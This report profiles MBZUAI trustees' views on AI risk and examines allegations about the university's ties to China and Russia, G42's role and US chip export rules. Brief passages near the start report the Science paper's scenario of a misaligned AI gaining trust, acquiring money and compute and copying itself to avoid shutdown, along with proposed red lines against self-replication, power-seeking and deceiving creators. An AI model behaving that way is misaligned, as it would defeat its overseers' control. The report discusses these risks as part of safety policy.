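Yao, who won the Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation, has taken extinction risk more seriously than anyone else on the first board. He made all of the following statements after his involvement with MBZUAI ended in 2020.

In October 2023 he joined Bengio, Russell and others at Ditchley Park in England for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The participants called for coordinated global action to keep uncontrolled AI development from endangering humanity. At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its creators.

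Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 co-authors published the fullest account of the reasoning, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in *Science* in May 2024. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that can act on their own, while nobody knew how to make such systems reliably pursue the intended goals. They said a system with the wrong goal could win people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself across networks to avoid being shut down, and that human extinction was a possible outcome.

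They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to prepare rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, because legislation may be too slow once the danger is visible. This partly addresses Xing's complaint that early laws may fit the technology badly, since the strictest rules would apply only if those capabilities appeared.

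### Kai-Fu Lee

Lee gave his best-known warning in *AI Superpowers* (2018), before he joined the board. He estimated that within 10 to 20 years it would be technically possible to automate 40 to 50 percent of US jobs. He feared mass unemployment, inequality and a loss of purpose among people who define themselves by their work. Like Xing, he thought AGI would need several scientific breakthroughs, and he considered the threat to jobs much closer.

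As a trustee, Lee gave a sharper warning about weapons. In *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, a September 2021 essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that autonomous weapons could make killing cheap and hard to trace. A hobbyist could already build a small drone that finds and attacks a particular person. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country knows who has attacked it, and Lee pointed out that a country attacked by anonymous drones may not know. The danger he described comes from people using AI to kill and doesn't require a system to escape their control.

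His company 01.AI released the weights of its Yi language models in November 2023, while he was still on the board. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 12 companies with published safety policies for advanced AI, and 01.AI is not among them. Such policies typically name the dangerous abilities that would lead a company to add safeguards or hold back a model.

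### Anil Jain and Michael Brady

Jain was studying the accuracy of face recognition long before he became a trustee. In *Face Recognition Performance: Role of Demographic Information* (2012), Brendan Klare, Jain and colleagues compared six algorithms on different groups of people. The three commercial algorithms, and two others that did not learn from training data, were consistently less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. The sixth, which could be trained, recognised members of a racial or age group better when the researchers trained it only on that group. Unrepresentative training data could therefore explain only part of the gap, since the two untrained algorithms had the same weakness.

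Jain was a trustee when he wrote *Biometrics: Trust, but Verify* (2021) with Debayan Deb and Joshua Engelsma. The paper gives five reasons why the public mistrusts biometric systems: doubts about accuracy, attacks on the systems, bias, unexplained decisions and the storage of personal data in central databases. It reviews technical remedies for each. These remedies do not settle when a government should be allowed to identify people, and a system that recognises every group equally well is also better suited to mass surveillance. No clear statement from Jain on the limits of state use has been found.

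No substantial statement by Brady on AI safety has been found from his time as interim president or since, although he has founded several medical-imaging companies whose products depend on doctors' trust.

### Peng Xiao and G42's commitments

G42, the company Peng Xiao runs, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as did 15 other organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Under these voluntary commitments, each signatory promised to publish a framework for dealing with severe risks from its most advanced models.

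G42 (2025) published its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* on 6 February, four days before the next summit opened in Paris. The framework defines "frontier capability thresholds" as the points at which a system's abilities call for stronger safeguards, and these thresholds cover biosecurity and cybersecurity risks. The company set up a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee compliance and promised independent audits. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) quoted the company as promising capability monitoring and "multi-layered safeguards".

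By December 2025, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and G42 was one of the 12 that METR listed as having published a policy. But the value of a policy depends on whether the company tests its models and acts on the results.

The framework is G42's own. MBZUAI has built models with G42 but has not announced a similar framework. The published tests of K2 Horizon did not cover biological weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model would cross G42's biosecurity threshold.

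Peng Xiao's remarks have been more general and more optimistic. In November 2025 he told GZERO Media (2025) that the creators of AI do not have enough control to program every intention into it, and that users are "co-creators" who influence it more the more they use it. Bengio might agree that creators lack this control, but he would see that as a reason for caution, because a system whose makers cannot fully set its goals may end up with the wrong ones.

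At a G42 company summit, Peng Xiao urged the audience to treat AI as an alternative form of intelligence that could elevate civilisation, according to Abu Dhabi SME Hub's *Sam Altman, Brad Smith and 2,400+ attendees join G42's 'Supercharged' AI summit*. He described it as both an opportunity and a responsibility. Jordan and Xing both object to treating AI as this kind of mind. At the Dubai AI Festival on 26 October 2026, Peng Xiao said the UAE could reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence instead of energy, as Abigael reported. The same report included a warning from the UAE's minister of state for AI about disruption to the public and private sectors.

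### Sultan Al Jaber

No substantial statement on AI safety is known from Al Jaber's five years as chairman. He also ran ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, and his best-known remarks on AI in that period concerned energy. At the ADIPEC energy conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2024, he described AI as a fast-growing source of electricity demand and a way to make the energy industry more efficient.

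### Which harms they take most seriously

| Main concern | Person | Link to MBZUAI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control and extinction | Yao | None |
| Concentrated power, unpaid data and badly designed systems | Jordan | None in 2018; laureate professor since 2022 |
| Job losses | Lee | None |
| Autonomous weapons | Lee | Trustee |
| Opaque systems that fail in new conditions | Rus | Trustee |
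| Unequal accuracy, weak security and loss of privacy | Jain | Trustee from 2019 |
| Biological and cyber risks | G42, under Peng Xiao | Peng Xiao was a trustee |

These concerns have different implications for open models. The problems that Rus and Jain study are reasons for openness, since outsiders can look for them in an open model. Biological misuse and loss of control are reasons to withhold the most capable models, since developers cannot undo a release. Jordan's main worry about openness would be whether the people who produced the training data get paid.

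## The dispute over links to China and the university's independence

In 2024 and 2025, analysts in the United States argued that China, and later Russia, could obtain American technology through MBZUAI. They documented honours, business partnerships and joint research, but no case of the university handing over controlled chips.

### Honours, partners and chips

The Jamestown Foundation (2024), a Washington think tank, made the first accusations on 15 August 2024 in an article by Cheryl Yu, one of its China specialists. She argued that the university suited Beijing's plans. In 2017 the Chinese government had called for joint AI research centres in the countries of the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme. In July 2019 China and the UAE agreed to build laboratories together and transfer technology, and Abu Dhabi founded MBZUAI within two months.

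The timing is weak evidence of Chinese influence, because the UAE had its own reasons to want an AI university. In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing*, published on 12 September 2024, Xing said the country had appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and wanted an economy less dependent on oil.

Yu's longest list of evidence consisted of Chinese honours and posts. Xing answered most of it in a letter to the foundation.

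| Person | Honour or post that Yu cited | Xing's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Xing, president | "Zhongguancun Overseas Strategic Scientist", 2017 | A one-time, unpaid honour with no duties |
| Kai-Fu Lee, trustee | An award for returned overseas students, 2018; board member of a think tank under China's science ministry, 2019 | Yu did not explain how these affected his work as a trustee |
| Andrew Yao, former trustee | Chinese Government Friendship Award, 2005 | An old and common kind of award; no involvement with MBZUAI since 2020 |
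| Min Wanli, former adviser | Science ministry's advisory committee on AI, 2018; a provincial talent programme, 2019 | No record that he attended a meeting; appointment ended |
| Michael Brady and Daniela Rus, trustees | Honorary professorships at Chinese universities | Common among leading academics |
| Anil Jain, trustee | Foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | None by name |

Xing is right that the awards prove little, since universities and academies worldwide honour foreign scientists. Lee's and Min's government-linked posts matter more because they involved advising, and both men took them up before MBZUAI announced its boards in October 2019. But Yu gave no example of either man passing on anything from the university.

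Two statements in Xing's letter conflict with other records. He wrote that most board members came from leading US and UK institutions, but only three of the seven did (Brady, Jain and Rus). The university's fact book, MBZUAI (2023), lists that board, and Middle East AI News reported that its membership stayed largely unchanged until 2025. Xing also dated Min's advisory appointment to 2021, but the launch release of October 2019, carried by Zawya, already names Min. The university may have announced the appointment first and made it formal later, though Xing did not say so.

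Xing did not answer some of the charges. Yu reported that an investment arm of the Suzhou city government was among the investors in Petuum, Xing's AI start-up. Xing did not mention Petuum in the letter or the Q&A.

He also did not discuss the Chinese companies that Yu named. In March 2023 MBZUAI signed a five-year research agreement with Infinite Brain Technologies of Beijing, which develops digital treatments for brain conditions. That month it also agreed to set up a biocomputing laboratory with BioMap, founded by the head of the Chinese search firm Baidu. The university lists both companies as partners in its fact book. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had given computing time to researchers affiliated with MBZUAI. Because Huawei supplied the technology in that case, it is poor evidence that American technology went to Chinese companies.

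The allegation about chips concerned more than 800 Nvidia processors on the campus, including 400 A100s, a model the United States barred from export to China in October 2022. Yu reasoned that if the university had these chips, Chinese researchers had access to them too. She did not identify anyone who had used them for a Chinese institution, so her evidence shows only that a transfer was possible.

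Xing replied that the university had bought the chips legally and kept "rigorous controls" over their use. He did not describe the controls or cite an outside audit of them. A legal purchase answers any suggestion of smuggling, but it does not show how the chips were used afterwards. Xing also compared the students' access to that of foreign students at American universities. In 2022–23, 45 of the university's 258 students came from China, the same number as from the UAE, but their nationality is not evidence that they misused the chips.

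Yu also objected that Xing was a co-investigator on a $4 million project funded by the US Department of Defense and intelligence agencies. Xing answered that he did this work in the United States as a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and that he had told both universities and the funders about his two posts. Yu offered no evidence that any of the money had reached Abu Dhabi.

### Research with military-linked universities

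The second article, *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists* (Yu, 2024), published on 6 September, had stronger evidence. Yu examined research papers and careers. She found that MBZUAI researchers had written papers with scientists at several institutions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, including the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Sciences. MBZUAI researchers had also worked with all of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities overseen by China's defence-industry authority. The Seven Sons and the National University of Defense Technology are on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

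The joint papers with PLA institutions included work on finding faults in networks of connected devices and protecting wireless systems from cyberattacks. Yu also listed 22 papers with the Seven Sons, on subjects such as drones, password security and computer vision. She found Chinese funding for 17 of them, though this money may have gone only to the Chinese co-authors.

One MBZUAI professor, Mohsen Guizani, had published at least 31 journal papers with researchers at PLA institutions or the Seven Sons. Yu did not say how many of them Guizani wrote while at MBZUAI.

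She also described a "career pipeline". In October 2019 Shao Ling, then a senior MBZUAI executive, presented its scholarships to students at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. Two MBZUAI researchers later took posts at universities in the group, one of them at the Harbin Institute of Technology. An assistant professor at MBZUAI was also a professor at Harbin, and his MBZUAI biography did not mention the Harbin post.

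People who write a paper together share methods and skills, so Yu's evidence of joint research showed actual transfer of knowledge, not just an opportunity for it. But she described much of the work as theoretical, and all of it as "upstream of potential military applications". She did not trace any of it to a weapon or other military system. She said only that it was "plausible" that researchers were using the chips in work that helped the PLA.

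Xing's letter dealt with the first article. In the MBZUAI Q&A, six days after the second article, he said that such connections were standard among top academics and did not imply foreign influence or improper transfer. Yu's own list gives this some support, since co-authors at Google, Microsoft and ETH Zurich appear on papers with the same Chinese universities. But Xing did not mention the PLA or the Seven Sons, or say whether MBZUAI treats military universities differently from civilian ones.

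### Exovera on Russia

In June 2025 the research firm Exovera extended the allegations to Russia. In the summary of its report *MBZUAI University Ties to China and Russia* (2025), it described faculty with connections to sanctioned Russian companies. It said two professors, Ivan Laptev and Maxim Panov, had long-standing affiliations with VisionLabs and DATADVANCE, which it called defence-related firms. It warned that the UAE could become a "pass through" between American researchers and sanctioned organisations.

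The summary does not describe any technology that passed through MBZUAI to Russia. Exovera warns that future cooperation "may inadvertently" lead to transfers, which is again a claim about what could happen. Xing's letter and Q&A came out nine months earlier and do not discuss Russia.

### Openness as a defence

In both replies, Xing said that the university's projects were open source. This answers a charge of secret research well, because outsiders can read published papers and examine released code. But publication does not limit who uses the results, so a PLA laboratory can download an MBZUAI paper or one of its K2 models as easily as anyone else.

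Openness weakens one part of Yu's case, because China's military gains little extra from having a co-author in Abu Dhabi if the result is public. It could still gain experience from doing the work, early knowledge of the results and perhaps time on the university's computers. The published paper would not show whether any of this had happened. Records of who used the computers, and for what, would be better evidence.

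### Full autonomy

Xing said in the Q&A that the university had operated with "full autonomy" since his appointment. He added that he had not engaged with the Chinese government or state enterprises on the university's policy, partnerships or sponsorships. None of the published evidence contradicts this second statement, but it covers only his own conduct. It leaves out private companies such as Huawei and BioMap, as well as research that individual professors arrange with Chinese universities.

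Xing's claim of full autonomy is too strong, because a 2019 Abu Dhabi law gives the emirate's government the final say on the university's budget and president. He may have meant that officials do not interfere in research, since the trustees can approve research policy without the Executive Council. In the same answer, he credited the UAE government's "full sponsorship".

A US filing raises the same problem. In June 2025 the public-relations firm Edelman, which is separate from the trustee Martin Edelman, registered MBZUAI as a client with the US Justice Department's FARA Unit (2025), which keeps the register of agents for foreign interests. The firm had signed a contract to promote the university abroad. It stated that a foreign government financed MBZUAI but did not supervise, own, direct or control it, and wrote "N/A" in the section for naming who does own and control it. The contract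 attached to the filing describes MBZUAI as a university established under the 2019 law, which affiliates it to the Executive Council.

The trustees must keep the university's strategy in line with Abu Dhabi's policy, so its dealings with China depend partly on that policy. This control by Abu Dhabi is not evidence of control by Beijing. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who became chairman of the board in 2025, is also the UAE president's special envoy to China, according to *Silicon Oasis*, an article published under the pen name Masa Rick in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

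### Peng Xiao and G42

Well before the Jamestown articles, American officials suspected G42, the company run by the trustee Peng Xiao, of close ties to China. According to the Washington Institute, White House officials reportedly raised their concerns with Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, in June 2023.

The most serious allegation is that G42 supplied Huawei with technology that the PLA later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. US intelligence agencies learned of the alleged transfer in 2022, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE*. The allegation concerns G42, not the university.

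G42 then moved closer to the United States. It decided to drop its Chinese hardware suppliers and announced in February 2024 that its investment arm had sold all its stakes in Chinese companies, including an estimated $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, which the Middle East Institute took as a sign that Abu Dhabi had chosen American technology. The break with China may be less complete than G42 suggested. Masa Rick reported that the investments had moved to Lunate, another firm in Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire.

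The trustees approve the university's partnerships, and G42 is one of its closest partners. The university and G42 build AI models together, according to Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent*. The Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which helped plan the university's courses and supervise its first doctoral students, is now part of G42. Peng Xiao therefore sits on the board that oversees the university's relationship with his own company.

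Xing said in the Q&A that trustees serve part-time and that "strict conflict of interest policies" keep their other connections from influencing their role. He did not describe the policies. Serving part-time does not reduce a trustee's legal powers. A rule could require Peng Xiao to abstain from votes on G42 contracts, but it would not make the university less dependent on G42.

G42's chief executive sits on the university's board, which may now make a transfer to China less likely. G42 needs American approval to buy the best chips, and a scandal at the university could put that approval at risk.

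### US chip rules since 2025

The United States has since given G42 much more access to chips. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the department's export-control office, issued a rule giving the UAE "enhanced favorable treatment".

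The rule lets the UAE government, G42 and the related company Core42 receive advanced AI chips without a licence, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The two companies lose this right on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies first. Several American firms, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can also receive chips in the UAE without a licence. The rule does not name MBZUAI.

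It is unclear whether the university counts as part of the government. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the exemption covers government agencies but excludes state-owned corporations and the contractors and grantees of agencies. MBZUAI is a separate legal person affiliated to the Executive Council and receives government money each year, so it could plausibly be either an agency or a grantee. To use the exemption, it would have to argue that it is a government agency, which would be hard to reconcile with Xing's claim of full autonomy. Otherwise it would need a licence or a place on the approved list. Any organisation in the UAE can apply for a place, and the US Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days.

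G42 could not avoid this by buying chips for the university, because the exemption applies only if every end user is on the list. Covington notes that, even with approval, a licence is still needed to supply chips for training AI models on behalf of Chinese organisations for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction. A joint project with a PLA university could fall under that rule even if MBZUAI were exempt.

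### Academic freedom

Little has been published criticising academic freedom at MBZUAI itself. Masa Rick told prospective students who valued academic freedom to look at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus and reconsider, but gave no example of censorship or punishment at MBZUAI. No direct reply from the university has been found. Xing had already said in the Q&A that the university upheld the principles of the Western academic tradition and was free to conduct advanced research.

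Xing has warned that suspicion of China could discourage international research and unfairly target people for their ethnicity, education or national origin. Masa Rick reported that MBZUAI attracts Chinese scientists trained in the United States partly because they face security scrutiny there, and that 25 of the university's 77 faculty members in early 2025 were from mainland China.

The 2019 law does not mention academic freedom or tenure, so a professor's protection against dismissal depends on the university's internal staff regulations. Researchers who study the government's use of surveillance may be more likely to need that protection than those who improve language models.
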